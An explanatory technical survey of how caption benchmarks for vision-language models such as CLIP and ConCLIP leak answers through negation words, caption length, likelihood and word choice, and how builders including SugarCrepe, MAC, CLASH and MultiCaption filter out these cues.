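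Singh and colleagues also point to SugarCrepe, where ConCLIP beat CLIP in 18 of 21 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average. A tendency to reject captions with negation words can't explain this gain, because SugarCrepe has no negated captions. Learning negation doesn't seem to explain it either. The version trained with L₂ alone, without negated captions, scored only 56% on CC-Neg but improved on SugarCrepe about as much as the full model. Most of the gain is on captions with an added detail, and ordinary training on COCO can produce a similar gain. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, such training raised CLIP's score on those captions from 75.1% to 85.6%.

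The distractor images are the best reason to expect the model to learn negation, since L₃ trains it on images that negated captions are meant to fit. But the distractors all come from COCO and the other images come from Conceptual Captions, so the model could have lowered L₃ partly by linking negation with the look of COCO photographs. Singh and colleagues do not report a test that would rule this out.

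Tests in which a negated caption can be true are a better way to settle the question. Park and colleagues ran two. In the existence part of the VALSE benchmark, one caption says something is in the picture and the other says it isn't, and either can be right. In NegRefCOCOg, their own benchmark, the model gets one description containing negation and has to choose which of two image regions fits it. Rejecting negation doesn't help there, because the model compares both regions with the same description. Chance is 50% on all three tests below, and both models are the ViT-B/32 version.

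| Test | Is the negated text ever true? | CLIP | ConCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Neg | Never | 65.7% | 99.7% |
| VALSE existence | In some items | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| NegRefCOCOg | Always, for one of the two regions | 57.7% | 55.5% |

ConCLIP beat CLIP by 34 points on CC-Neg but by less than a point on VALSE, and it scored slightly lower than CLIP on NegRefCOCOg. With larger versions of both models, ConCLIP scored lower than CLIP on both of Park and colleagues' tests. The biggest gap was on VALSE, where the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP scored 69.5% and ConCLIP 62.6%.

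Alhamoud and colleagues got similar results with NegBench, a benchmark in which true captions can also contain negation. On its four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the original CLIP scored at most 39%, and ConCLIP did no better overall. They also tested the models' image search on a set of pictures that includes close matches differing by one object. Adding a negated detail to the search text made ConCLIP 18 percentage points less likely to rank the right image in its top five.

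Their plots of the text vectors suggest why. Unlike CLIP, ConCLIP clearly separates positive sentences from negative ones, but its vectors for negative sentences about different objects all gather near a single point. "There is no dog" and "there is no cat" get almost the same vector. This is good enough for CC-Neg, where the model only has to rank the negated caption below the true one, but it is little use for finding a picture without a dog, because the vector has lost most of the information about what should be missing.

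The evidence therefore suggests that ConCLIP learned to treat negation words as a sign that a caption is wrong. Unlike CLIP, it learned to distinguish a sentence with "not" from the same sentence without it, but it did not learn to use the rest of the sentence to work out what should be absent from the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute this to training data that relied too heavily on one sentence pattern, which would also explain why ConCLIP does badly on differently worded negation. The two explanations are compatible, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

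The limitation doesn't seem to come from CLIP's text encoder itself. Park and colleagues trained the same encoder on captions whose negation is true of the picture, for instance captions saying that an object one might expect to see is absent. Their model, NegationCLIP, scored 80.2% on VALSE and 64.1% on NegRefCOCOg. Both scores are well above ConCLIP's, though the second is still low.

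## How do benchmark builders keep negation words out?

Benchmark builders can write false captions without "not" so that a model can't score well just by rejecting that word. SugarCrepe did this in 2023 by leaving out the whole negation category. Avoiding negation is harder when a language model chooses its own edits, because inserting "not" is an easy way to make a caption false. Some builders tell the language model to avoid negation, some allow only edits that can't introduce it, and some filter the finished text for negation words.

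### The ban in MAC

Ahn and colleagues presented MAC at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025. MAC is more a procedure than a fixed set of captions. It measures how well a language model can write captions that fool a chosen target model. For pictures, the target is CLIP and the true captions come from COCO. For videos (from MSRVTT) and sound clips (from AudioCaps), the target is LanguageBind, a similar model that puts several kinds of media into one vector space.

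The captions come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model that sees the true caption but not the picture. Its prompt has three requirements:

- An image–text model should score the new caption higher than the old one.
- The new caption should contradict the old one but "avoid simple negations". The prompt gives "no", "not", "empty" and "without" as examples.
- The new caption should differ by only a few words, which for COCO means at most five.

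Ahn and colleagues also wrote eight narrower prompts that each ask for one kind of edit, such as replacing an object or swapping two adjectives. All eight repeat the ban on negation. Captions from the general prompt fooled the target models more often, so they used that prompt for their main results.

A language model may ignore the instruction, as some crowd workers ignored a similar one years earlier, so MAC also checks the finished captions.

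### The four conditions

Here, t is the true caption, t′ is the altered caption, and x is the picture, video or sound. I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An altered caption must meet four conditions.

The cross-modal condition is that the target model prefers the altered caption:

s₁ = I( cos(t′, x) > cos(t, x) )

The unimodal condition, which uses only the text, is that the true caption does not entail the altered one. Three NLI models each give an entailment score E between 0 and 1, and all three scores have to be below 0.5:

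s₂ = I(E₁ < 0.5) × I(E₂ < 0.5) × I(E₃ < 0.5)

This rules out paraphrases, which could fool CLIP without being false. GPT-4 agreed with the three models' verdicts on over 93% of 1,000 captions.

The distance condition is that the two captions are still nearly the same:

s₃ = I( d(t, t′) < L/2 )

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one caption into the other. L is the average caption length in the dataset. For COCO, L/2 is about 5.21. Without this condition, a generator could write an unrelated sentence that happened to score well.

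The auxiliary condition, s₄, is a rule-based check of the words in the altered caption. It equals 1 if the caption follows all the preset rules, including the ban on negation. If the prompt asked for a swap, the check also confirms that the generator swapped two words and changed nothing else.

The success rate R is the share of the M captions that meet all four conditions:

R = (1/M) Σ s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

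Multiplying the conditions means that a caption that fails any one of them counts as a failure.

### Why "not" needs its own rule

The first three conditions would do little to keep negation out. For example, the caption "A baby is sitting on a bed and not reaching for the laptop keys" has an edit distance of 1, well under the limit. All three NLI models should give it a low entailment score because it contradicts the true caption.

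The remaining condition is the cross-modal one. Adding "not" barely changes CLIP's score, so either caption could score higher. If the negated caption scores lower, the generator can try another negation, such as "not sitting" or "no laptop keys".

On about 34% of CC-Neg's items, CLIP scored the negated caption higher than the original. At that rate, a generator that only negated captions would fool CLIP with about a third of COCO captions on the first attempt, slightly more than the 28.52% Llama managed with MAC's prompt. But most of the captions with which Llama fooled CLIP failed another condition, and only 6.88% of its captions met all four. Simple negations would nearly always meet the unimodal and distance conditions, so without the ban about a third of them would count as successes. The comparison is loose, since MAC uses different pictures and a larger version of CLIP, but it suggests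 that negation would be an easy way to succeed if it were allowed.

Ahn and colleagues report no experiment without the ban, so its effect on the success rate is unknown. They also don't list the words that the auxiliary check rejects.

### What the generator achieved

Llama's success rate on COCO rose from 6.88% to 42.10%. Part of the increase came from giving it four attempts per caption and part from training it:

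| Generator | Attempts | Fooled CLIP | Met all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 28.52% | 6.88% |
| Untrained | 4 | 37.29% | 19.19% |
| Trained | 4 | 43.08% | 34.64% |
| Trained on candidates from 64 attempts | 4 | 48.29% | 42.03% |
| The same, with candidates chosen for variety | 4 | 47.93% | 42.10% |

With four attempts, a caption counts as a success if at least one of the four candidates meets every condition. Ahn and colleagues generated several candidates with Llama for each caption in a separate part of the dataset, kept one successful candidate per caption, and trained Llama to produce it. They call this self-training because the model learns from its own successful candidates and needs no human examples.

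LanguageBind was at least as easy to fool. The success rate rose from 7.7% to 45.6% on videos and from 10.5% to 52.9% on sound clips. For the videos, Ahn and colleagues report each condition separately:

| Generator | Cross-modal | Unimodal | Distance | Auxiliary | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1 attempt | 32.2% | 40.8% | 74.9% | 98.1% | 7.7% |
| Untrained, 4 attempts | 42.4% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 97.9% | 24.8% |
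| Fully trained, 4 attempts | 53.5% | 76.6% | 95.5% | 100% | 45.6% |

Even the untrained generator passed the auxiliary check 98.1% of the time. Without the word list, it is hard to tell whether Llama nearly always complied with the ban on negation or the check missed some of the negation in its output.

The remaining 1.9% can still matter, because a word that is rare in everything the generator writes can be much more common among the captions that pass. Across the 1,000 test videos, 19 captions failed the auxiliary check and 77 met all four conditions. If all 19 contained negation, which easily meets the unimodal and distance conditions, many could have succeeded without the check. In the worst case, they would have made up 19 of 96 successful captions, or 20%, and the word-spotting rule would have scored 60% on those 96 items (½ + ½ × 0.20), assuming that the true captions contained no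 negation.

After training, the auxiliary pass rate was between 99.8% and 100%. This makes sense because every example used to train Llama had passed the check, so none contained a forbidden word. Without the check, training could easily have made forbidden words more common, because it reinforces whatever works, and "not" might have worked very well.

### When another word becomes the marker

The same process can make any other successful word too common. Ahn and colleagues found "weapon" among the inserted words in more than 25% of outputs from three other methods, and "vintage" in more than 3%. If a quarter of false captions contain "weapon" and no true captions do, a rule that rejects "weapon" scores 62.5%. A list of negation words would not catch this new marker.

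To measure this, they break each alteration down into individual changes. Each change is labelled with the operation (insertion or deletion), the part of speech and the word's dictionary form. Replacing "bed" with "sofa", for example, gives the deletion of the noun "bed" and the insertion of the noun "sofa". They then calculate the entropy of all the changes in the dataset:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of all changes that are of type j. If every alteration consisted of inserting "not", there would be one type with a share of 1, and H would be 0. With four equally common types, H would be log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A generator could also raise H by writing random text, so only captions that meet the distance condition count.

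Entropy is easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally common changes that would give the same value. The published figures fit natural logarithms, which gives these results for COCO:

| Method | Success rate | H | e^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCOCO, "Danger" version, 1 attempt | 7.88% | 4.454 | 86 |
| MAC, untrained, 1 attempt | 6.88% | 7.562 | about 1,920 |
| MAC, trained on candidates from 64 attempts | 42.03% | 7.452 | about 1,720 |
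| MAC, the same with candidates chosen for variety | 42.10% | 7.747 | about 2,310 |

RoCOCO, an earlier benchmark that replaces words in COCO captions, had a slightly higher success rate than untrained Llama when each had one attempt, but far less variety, so success rate alone is not enough to compare the two methods.

Ordinary self-training made the captions less varied. Ahn and colleagues corrected this by changing how they picked the training examples. They started with a random successful candidate for each caption, then went through the captions one by one, switching each to the successful candidate that gave the whole set the highest entropy. They repeated this pass several times. The success rate stayed the same and the variety increased. No single change then accounted for as much as 1% of the total, so a rule based on one such word would do hardly better than chance.

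High entropy is a limited safeguard because it describes only the changes and doesn't compare the false captions with the true ones. If builders inserted a thousand different words, entropy would be high even if none of those words ever occurred in a true caption. A classifier that learned all thousand could then easily pick out the false captions.

### Edits that leave no room for negation

A builder can also define the edit so narrowly that it excludes negation. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to change exactly one object or verifiable attribute in a COCO caption, such as colour, number, shape, material or texture, and to keep the rest the same. In the prompt's example, "A fluffy white cat sitting on a red couch" becomes "A fluffy black cat sitting on a red couch".

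The prompt rules out changes to any word with only two states, such as man and woman, open and closed, or indoor and outdoor, but it doesn't mention "no" or "not". Popordanoska and colleagues don't explain the two-state rule, but it suits their test, in which a question about the changed element needs three plausible answers. "What colour is the cat?" has many possible answers, but a question about whether a door is open or closed has only two. The rule also excludes words that work much like a negation, since "closed" means "not open".

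Further checks make negations unlikely to get into the benchmark. A program confirms that the old word is in the old caption and the new word is in the new one. A second language model then checks that both words name objects or both name verifiable attributes, and that they aren't synonyms. "Not white" should fail because it isn't a colour. About half of the roughly 30,000 generated items passed the automatic checks, and people reviewed the 1,289 items in the test set.

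This approach doesn't depend on anyone listing all the ways to express negation, but it leaves changed actions and swapped roles out of the main set, which therefore can't show whether a model knows who is doing what to whom. Popordanoska and colleagues also built a set of 271 spatial conflicts, such as left versus right, which were harder to detect. GPT-5 detected 68.2% of them, compared with 86.8% of the object and attribute conflicts.

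Removing negation doesn't remove every regularity. CLASH shows the model one caption with the picture, and in the main test "conflicting information" is always the right answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore ran a second test that included unaltered captions. InstructBLIP, the best of the open models on conflicts, detected 63.5% of them but correctly answered only 42.7% of the questions about unaltered captions. Some of its success may come from reporting conflicts too readily. When they trained other models on CLASH, they used altered and unaltered captions equally often to avoid teaching this bias.

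### Filtering text that people have already written

Benchmark builders can't use instructions to keep negation words out of text that already exists. *MultiCaption* (Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) collected pairs of claims about the same image or video from the work of professional fact-checkers. It has 11,088 pairs in 64 languages, and the task is to decide whether the two claims in a pair contradict each other.

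For the contradictions, Martins Frade and colleagues paired a false claim with the title of the article that debunked it. Many such titles are just denials of the claim. For example, the title for the claim "Image of the protest in France 2025" might be "This image is not from France". The negation is then in the true statement, the reverse of CREPE and CC-Neg, but it would still give away the label because a pair containing a denial is almost certainly a contradiction. The researchers therefore wanted titles that describe what the picture really shows, without mentioning the false claim.

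One group of benchmark builders removed titles that contained any of about 90 terms. Besides "not", "no" and "never", the list includes words such as "fake", "hoax" and "photoshop", phrases such as "is from" and "shared as", and the question mark. They then checked the first batch of remaining pairs by hand and kept 722.

The second batch was too large for that, so they had GPT-5 check it. GPT-5 classed 44% of the 8,197 pairs left by the word filter as containing an explicit denial, though its instructions defined denial broadly enough to include phrases such as "original photo shows". Even so, the filter's 90 terms had missed many denials, despite being written for this one kind of text. Another 31% of the pairs were neither denials nor contradictions, mostly because the title only restated the claim. That left 2,072 pairs, about a quarter.

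GPT-5 judged 874 pairs that people had already checked, and 88.7% of the pairs it accepted were valid. If it did as well on the second batch, roughly 230 of the 2,072 pairs are invalid.

The filtering probably made the test harder. In COSMOS, an older English dataset for a similar task, 56% of the contradictory pairs contain one of the listed terms. If none of the other pairs did, calling a pair contradictory whenever it contained a listed term would score 78%. Mistral-7B, a small language model, scored 82.3% on COSMOS without extra training and 64.4% on MultiCaption in English translation. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the filter may explain only part of this gap.

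A model that never sees a denial in training may not learn to recognise one. Some models trained on the filtered pairs did badly on COSMOS, and Martins Frade and colleagues attributed this partly to the negation in COSMOS. They responded by adding 1,608 pairs with direct negations to the training data, while keeping the test set free of them.

### What a word list misses

Negation takes many forms besides "no" and "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into five main kinds. The table applies these categories to the baby caption and compares them with the four words in MAC's prompt.

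| Kind of negation | Altered caption | Contains "no", "not", "empty" or "without"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | A baby is sitting on a bed and not reaching for the laptop keys | Yes |
| Exclusion | A baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for everything except the laptop keys | No |
| Affixal (a prefix or suffix) | A baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for the keyless laptop | No |
| Implicit (a word with a negative meaning) | A baby is sitting on a bed and avoiding the laptop keys | No |
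| Contrasting (opposites) | A baby is sitting under a bed and reaching for the laptop keys | No |

Benchmark builders have no reason to ban the last kind. "Under" is as natural in a true caption as in a false one, so the model has to use the picture. The three kinds above it are riskier because they are probably rare in true captions and could easily become markers of false ones.

Language models can switch between forms of negation. When Petcu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for passages with a negative prefix or suffix and the source text had none, it sometimes rewrote a phrase, for example turning "not possible" into "impossible". A generator forbidden to write "not" could do the same. Something similar happened with the Chinese dataset OCNLI, where "only" became a strong cue after the builders limited negation. MAC's prompt lists its four banned words only as examples, so Llama may have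 applied the ban more broadly, but a program that checks for exact words catches only the words on its list.

In *What "Not" to Detect*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write captions containing negation for a training set called CoVAND and let it choose the wording. They counted 57,874 uses of negation in 48,761 captions. Of these uses, 83.4% were plain markers ("not", "no", "without", "never" and "n't"). A short list of those markers would miss the other 16.6%, which were forms such as "lacks", "devoid of", "instead of", "un-" and "-less".

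A check for only the plain markers would miss about one use in six. The share of captions it misses would be smaller, because some captions contain more than one marker. But GPT-4o was allowed to use "not" here, and a generator that has to avoid it would probably use the other forms more often.

A longer list is possible. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, combined two earlier collections into an inventory of 214 negation cues and used it to find negation in Wikipedia:

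| Type of cue | Number of cues | Most common cue | Its share of that type | Share of the three most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 36 | not | 41.8% | 65% |
| Several words | 11 | rather than | 31.1% | 71% |
| Prefix or suffix | 167 | unable | 10.3% | 24% |

The first two types are fairly easy to cover, since three entries account for about two-thirds of each. Prefixes and suffixes are much harder because their uses are spread over many rare words. The rarest word in the inventory, "uncarved", accounts for 0.004% of its type.

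The list of negation cues seems nearly complete for Wikipedia. When Tan and Blanco checked 500 of the sentence pairs they had collected, only three contained a cue that was not on the list. Captions use different words, so a list for a caption benchmark might need more entries, such as "shirtless" or "unmade".

Deciding which words count as negation is partly a matter of judgement. Tan and Blanco left out "loss", which one of their sources treats as a cue, because it doesn't express negation explicitly. MAC's prompt includes "empty", which isn't grammatically a negation but often functions as one. "Empty" was also one of the words that signalled contradiction in SNLI.

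### What a word list wrongly rejects

A list long enough to catch most negation will also catch harmless text. The simplest mistake is to search for letters instead of words, which finds "no" in "snow" and "not" in "another". Searching for whole words solves this, but prefixes are still a problem because the same letters can be negative in one word and not in another. Tan and Blanco point out that "a-" is negative in "atypical" but not in "attention". In captions, a search for "un-" and "in-" would find "under", "uniform" and "inside". Tan and Blanco therefore match complete words against a dictionary of negative forms. They also look for the longest match first, so that "no longer" counts as one cue and not as an instance of "no".

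Even a whole-word match can be harmless. A street photograph may well show a "no parking" sign, and "an empty beach" is an ordinary description. Martins Frade and colleagues' list contains "old", "before", "since" and "but", none of which is a negation. They included "old" because it often occurs in titles that debunk a recycled photograph, but the filter would also remove a harmless title about an old bridge. When they later used the list to find titles that did deny a claim, they dropped 15 terms, including "not", as unreliable.

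Wrongly rejecting an item does little harm to most caption benchmarks. Kang and colleagues report that negation words make up 0.04% of the words in Flickr30k, a popular caption dataset. At that rate, only about 1 in 250 ten-word captions would contain one, so a builder with thousands of captions would still have almost all of them after rejecting those with negation words.

A check for negation words can create a new cue if it applies only to the false captions. Suppose the true caption is "An empty beach at sunset" and the generator changes "sunset" to "noon". Both captions contain "empty", so the word doesn't help tell them apart. But a check that rejects every false caption with "empty" would reject this one and might keep "A crowded beach at sunset". "Empty" would then be a sign that a caption is true. Builders can avoid this by checking only the words that the generator inserted, or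 by removing the true caption along with the rejected false one.

### Are contradictions with "not" easier to spot?

The case for all these bans assumes that obvious negation makes a false statement easier to recognise. In 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, tested this directly, though with text alone. They took 235 statements about grammar from articles in a linguistics journal and treated them as true. They then used two false versions of each, as in this example about Warlpiri, an Australian language:

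- True: "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject."
- Simple negation: "In Warlpiri, intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject."
- Contradiction without negation: "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an ergative subject."

A program wrote the simple negations. Language models wrote the other contradictions, using a prompt that banned words such as "no" and "not" on the assumption that negation would be too easy to detect. Catalán Gris and Gerdes then reviewed the results by hand.

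GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer versions have since replaced, judged the statements one at a time. It was right 70.2% of the time when the false statements were simple negations and 72.1% when they were contradictions without negation. It rejected about 209 of the 235 negated statements and about 217 of the contradictions without negation. Catalán Gris and Gerdes had expected a difference in the opposite direction, but they did not test whether this small one could be due to chance.

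The result was similar when GPT-5.2 saw a true and a false statement together and had to choose the more accurate one. With the true statement first, it chose correctly 77.0% of the time against a simple negation and 80.9% of the time against the other kind of false statement. With the true statement second, the figures were 73.2% and 78.3%.

GPT-5.2 did not treat "not" as a sign of falsehood, but it had no training on these items and no feedback that could have taught it that the negated statement was always the false one. ConCLIP did have such training, and it learned to use the marker almost perfectly. The ban on negation words therefore matters most when models train on captions made in the same way as the test captions. It matters less for a model that has not trained on such captions, although nobody can be sure that a published benchmark, or data like it, has stayed out of a model's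 training.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by their wording. The best got 51.2%, about the same as guessing. This doesn't show that the negation ban worked, because the researchers had balanced the sample to include 22 statements of each kind: true with negation, true without, false with and false without. Negation could not have helped the classifiers on this sample, even if the ban had failed. And with only 88 statements in total, the classifiers had little chance of learning any subtler cue.

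## Which other cues give away the false caption, and does filtering remove them?

SugarCrepe contains no negated captions, yet a language model without vision beat CLIP on the items whose false caption adds an object. A text-only model can use any difference that tends to separate true captions from false ones, not just negation. Benchmark builders have tried to remove such cues by controlling how they write the captions and by deleting items afterwards.

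### Five more cues

| Cue | True caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible content | Bears play fight in the water | Bears play fight in the soda |
| Bad grammar | A man sitting in front of a laptop | A man sitting around front of a laptop |
| Length | A bench at the beach next to the sea | An umbrella and a bench at the beach next to the sea |
| Likelihood | A baby on a bed reaching for the laptop keys | A baby on a bed reaching for the piano keys |
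| Word choice | A giraffe standing in a field | An elephant standing in a field |

The bear, laptop and beach examples come from Hsieh and colleagues, with the first two slightly shortened. Older benchmarks typically contain implausible and ungrammatical captions because their programs replaced or shuffled words without regard for meaning. Examples include "The grass is eating the horse" and "Books the looking at people are" from ARO, and "Empty zebras" from VL-CheckList.

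Likelihood is the probability that a language model gives a sentence. Nonsense, bad grammar and extra words lower it, so it overlaps with the other cues, but milder differences also affect it, such as the mention of a piano where one is unlikely. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2, a small text-only language model, on ARO. GPT-2 had about as many parameters as the text encoder of a typical vision-language model, and it did as well as such models or better without seeing any images.

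Word choice is the hardest cue to notice because each caption looks fine when read alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*, had GPT write false versions of COCO captions. GPT often replaced "giraffe" with "elephant" and "airplane" with "boat", so "giraffe" became a sign of a true caption and "elephant" a sign of a false one. "Weapon" was similarly overused in the methods examined for MAC. When GPT rearranged a caption's words instead, it produced too many colourful animals next to black objects. The true captions also had recurring subjects, such as surfers and motorcycles, which are common in COCO.

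Li and colleagues trained BERT, a text model, to tell the true captions from the false ones. It scored 75.9%, where chance is 50%. A grammar or plausibility check would not have caught this, because an elephant in a field is grammatical and plausible. The pattern appears only when all the true captions are compared with all the false ones. As long as people write all the true captions and a machine writes all the false ones, any habit of the machine can become a cue.

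### SugarCrepe's two blind scorers

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues measured how far implausibility and bad grammar alone could take a model. They used Vera, which rates how well a statement agrees with common sense, and a small model that rates grammar. Each scored the captions without the image and chose the one with the highest score. They compared the two scorers with 17 CLIP models on ten tasks from CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList. These are five of the ten:

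| Task | Vera | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

On nine of the ten tasks, at least one of the blind scorers beat every CLIP model. The exception was VL-CheckList's object task, which mostly requires recognising what is in the picture, and CLIP is good at that.

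Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe in three stages to get rid of these two cues.

ChatGPT wrote the false captions. To replace an object, for example, it listed the nouns in the true caption, picked one, suggested a substitute and wrote the new sentence. The prompt required the result to be fluent, grammatical and logical. The older method had produced a caption about bears play fighting in soda, while ChatGPT wrote "A flock of ducks play fight in the water."

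People compared the new captions with the pictures and removed any that were still true. For example, changing "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" to "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa" may leave the caption just as accurate.

A refinement algorithm deleted items until neither Vera nor the grammar model could do better than chance. This is a form of adversarial filtering, which removes items that a chosen text-only model can answer.

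The finished SugarCrepe benchmark has 7,512 items. In 3,846 of them the false caption replaces an object, attribute or relation, in 912 it swaps two objects or attributes, and in 2,754 it adds an object or attribute. In a sample of 100 swapped captions, a human judge found SugarCrepe's version more sensible than the older method's in 68 cases and less sensible in 4, with 28 ties.

### The refinement algorithm

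The algorithm has four steps:

1. Score both captions of every item with both models, and subtract the false caption's score from the true one's. This gives two gaps, each between −1 and 1:

   g₁ = Vera(true) − Vera(false)

   g₂ = Grammar(true) − Grammar(false)

   A positive gap means that the model prefers the true caption.

2. Place each item at the point (g₁, g₂) in a square, and divide the square into 100 × 100 cells.
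3. Pair each cell with the one directly opposite it through the centre. The cell containing (0.03, −0.05), for example, goes with the one containing (−0.03, 0.05).
4. Keep equally many items from both cells of a pair. The cell with fewer items keeps them all, and the other keeps a random sample of the same size.

A toy version with 100 items and only four cells shows the effect:

| | Grammar model prefers the true caption | Grammar model prefers the false caption |
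|---|---|---|
| Vera prefers the true caption | 60 | 18 |
| Vera prefers the false caption | 12 | 10 |

Vera gets 78 of these items right (60 + 18), and the grammar model gets 72 right (60 + 12). The cells with 60 and 10 items are opposite each other, so they are each cut to 10. The cells with 18 and 12 are also opposite, so they are each cut to 12. Of the 44 remaining items, Vera and the grammar model each get 22 right (10 + 12), or 50%.

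With only four cells, the size of the gap could still reveal which caption is false. Suppose that among the 44 items, Vera's gap was large whenever it was right and small whenever it was wrong. A rule that picked Vera's choice when the gap was large and the other caption when it was small would then get every item right. Using 10,000 cells largely prevents this, because each remaining item has a counterpart with gaps of about the same size in the opposite direction.

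The toy version discards 56 of the 100 items, including 50 on which both models preferred the true caption. Refinement therefore also removes badly written captions, as *SCRAMBLe* (2025) explains for the similar procedure it uses to make training data. People's captions usually score well for grammar and plausibility, so few items have a false caption that scores far better than the true one. The algorithm would need such an item in order to keep one with a nonsensical false caption.

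On the finished benchmark, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each of the seven types of edit, and the grammar model scored 50.0% on all of them. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) also reported that text-only baselines fail on SugarCrepe, but the baseline scores came from Hsieh and colleagues, so this was not an independent check. Hsieh and colleagues warned that they had addressed only two cues and that a model might exploit others.

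### What other text-only models could still see

Udandarao and colleagues confirmed this in 2025. They surveyed 17 benchmarks and tested many of them with text-only models, including the language model LLaMA2-13B. They scored each caption C, which has |C| tokens, in two ways:

L_unnorm(C) = log P(C)

L_norm(C) = (1/|C|) × log P(C)

The first is the total log-probability, which favours shorter captions. The second is the average per token, which they use to measure plausibility.

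The total and the average can rank the captions differently. Suppose a true caption has 10 tokens and a total of −30, and the false caption adds two tokens that bring the total to −34. The true caption has the higher total, but the false caption has the higher average, about −2.8 compared with −3.0. This happens whenever the added words are easier to predict than the rest of the sentence.

Udandarao and colleagues also trained what they call a blind captioner. They trained a captioning model on web images and their captions, trained it further on COCO, and then tested it without any images. It chose the caption with the higher average log-probability. On SugarCrepe, they got these results:

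| Type of edit | CLIP, with the image | LLaMA2-13B, average | LLaMA2-13B, total | Blind captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an attribute | 68.2% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Add an object | 77.2% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Replace an attribute | 80.0% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Replace a relation | 69.2% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 81.6% |
| Replace an object | 90.9% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| Swap attributes | 64.0% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
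| Swap objects | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

Length explains the jump from 51.6% to 93.6% on added attributes and helps explain the 16.3% on added objects. A score that far below 50% is also a cue, because choosing the caption with the lower average would be right 83.7% of the time.

Length can't fully explain the blind captioner's results, since it used the average and still got 97.8% and 99.3% on the two kinds of addition. SugarCrepe's prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructed ChatGPT to make added attributes "plausible but uncommon". A model trained on many captions would probably assign a lower probability to an uncommon attribute, even if the sentence makes sense.

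Familiarity with COCO also helped. Further training on COCO captions raised the average score of a text-only version of the captioner from 78.8% to 82.3%, and its score on replaced objects from 58.2% to 71.1%. SugarCrepe's true captions come from COCO and its false ones from ChatGPT's edits, so knowing how COCO's writers describe things helps to tell them apart. Learning from images made almost no difference, as the version that had also trained on images scored 82.4%.

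Some SugarCrepe scores are still meaningful despite these results. On replaced objects, CLIP beat the blind captioner by 19 points, so the image clearly helped it. The results also don't show that CLIP used the text cues. It scored only 68.2% on added attributes, where the text alone was enough to score 99.3%, so it missed most of the cues in the wording. But a model with a stronger grasp of language could score well on the additions, which make up more than a third of the benchmark, without using the image any better.

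Other benchmarks have the same problem as SugarCrepe. On VL-CheckList, the best blind captioner averaged 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for CLIP. Images can also give away the answer. Some benchmarks pair a real photograph with a false image from an image generator, and a model can learn to tell the two apart without reading the caption.

### Why the filter missed these cues

Udandarao and colleagues took the grammar model that had helped filter SugarCrepe and compared it with three other text-only models. Two are from the same family as the grammar model but were trained differently. The third, Flan-T5-XL, is a larger general-purpose language model.

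| Text-only model | Added objects | Replaced relations | Average of all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used as the filter | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Same family, trained on MRPC | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Same family, trained on QQP | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

The filter worked against the model it was built around, but it left many cues that other models could exploit. The algorithm uses only each item's gaps in grammar and plausibility, so it balances other properties of the captions only as far as they correlate with those two.

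Filtering can leave a length cue in place. One example in SugarCrepe's prompt, "An elephant and a squirrel standing under the shade of a tree", is about as grammatical and plausible as the same sentence without the squirrel. An item like this has gaps near zero, so the algorithm is unlikely to remove it. If all 100 items in the toy grid had a longer false caption, so would all 44 that remained after filtering. Vera and the grammar model would score 50% on those 44, and a rule that picked the shorter caption would score 100%.

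Adding a length check would deal with that rule but not the next one someone finds. Each extra scorer also adds a dimension to the grid, so the same items spread over many more cells and fewer of them have a counterpart.

A filter can learn cues such as "elephant" from the data, so no one has to list them in advance. Li and colleagues split their captions into five parts, trained BERT on four of them and had it label the captions in the fifth as true or false, without images. They then removed the 30% of correctly labeled captions about which BERT was most confident, and repeated the process for each part.

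To check the result, they trained a text-only model on 80% of the remaining captions and tested it on the other 20%:

| Share removed | Text-only score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 68.2% |
| 20% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 56.4% |
| 50% | 51.3% |

Filtering stopped at 30% because these were training captions, and removing more than 30% to 40% left too few to learn from. The same check on SugarCrepe gave 69.0%, so a text-only model could still learn to recognise many of its false captions after the refinement.

 

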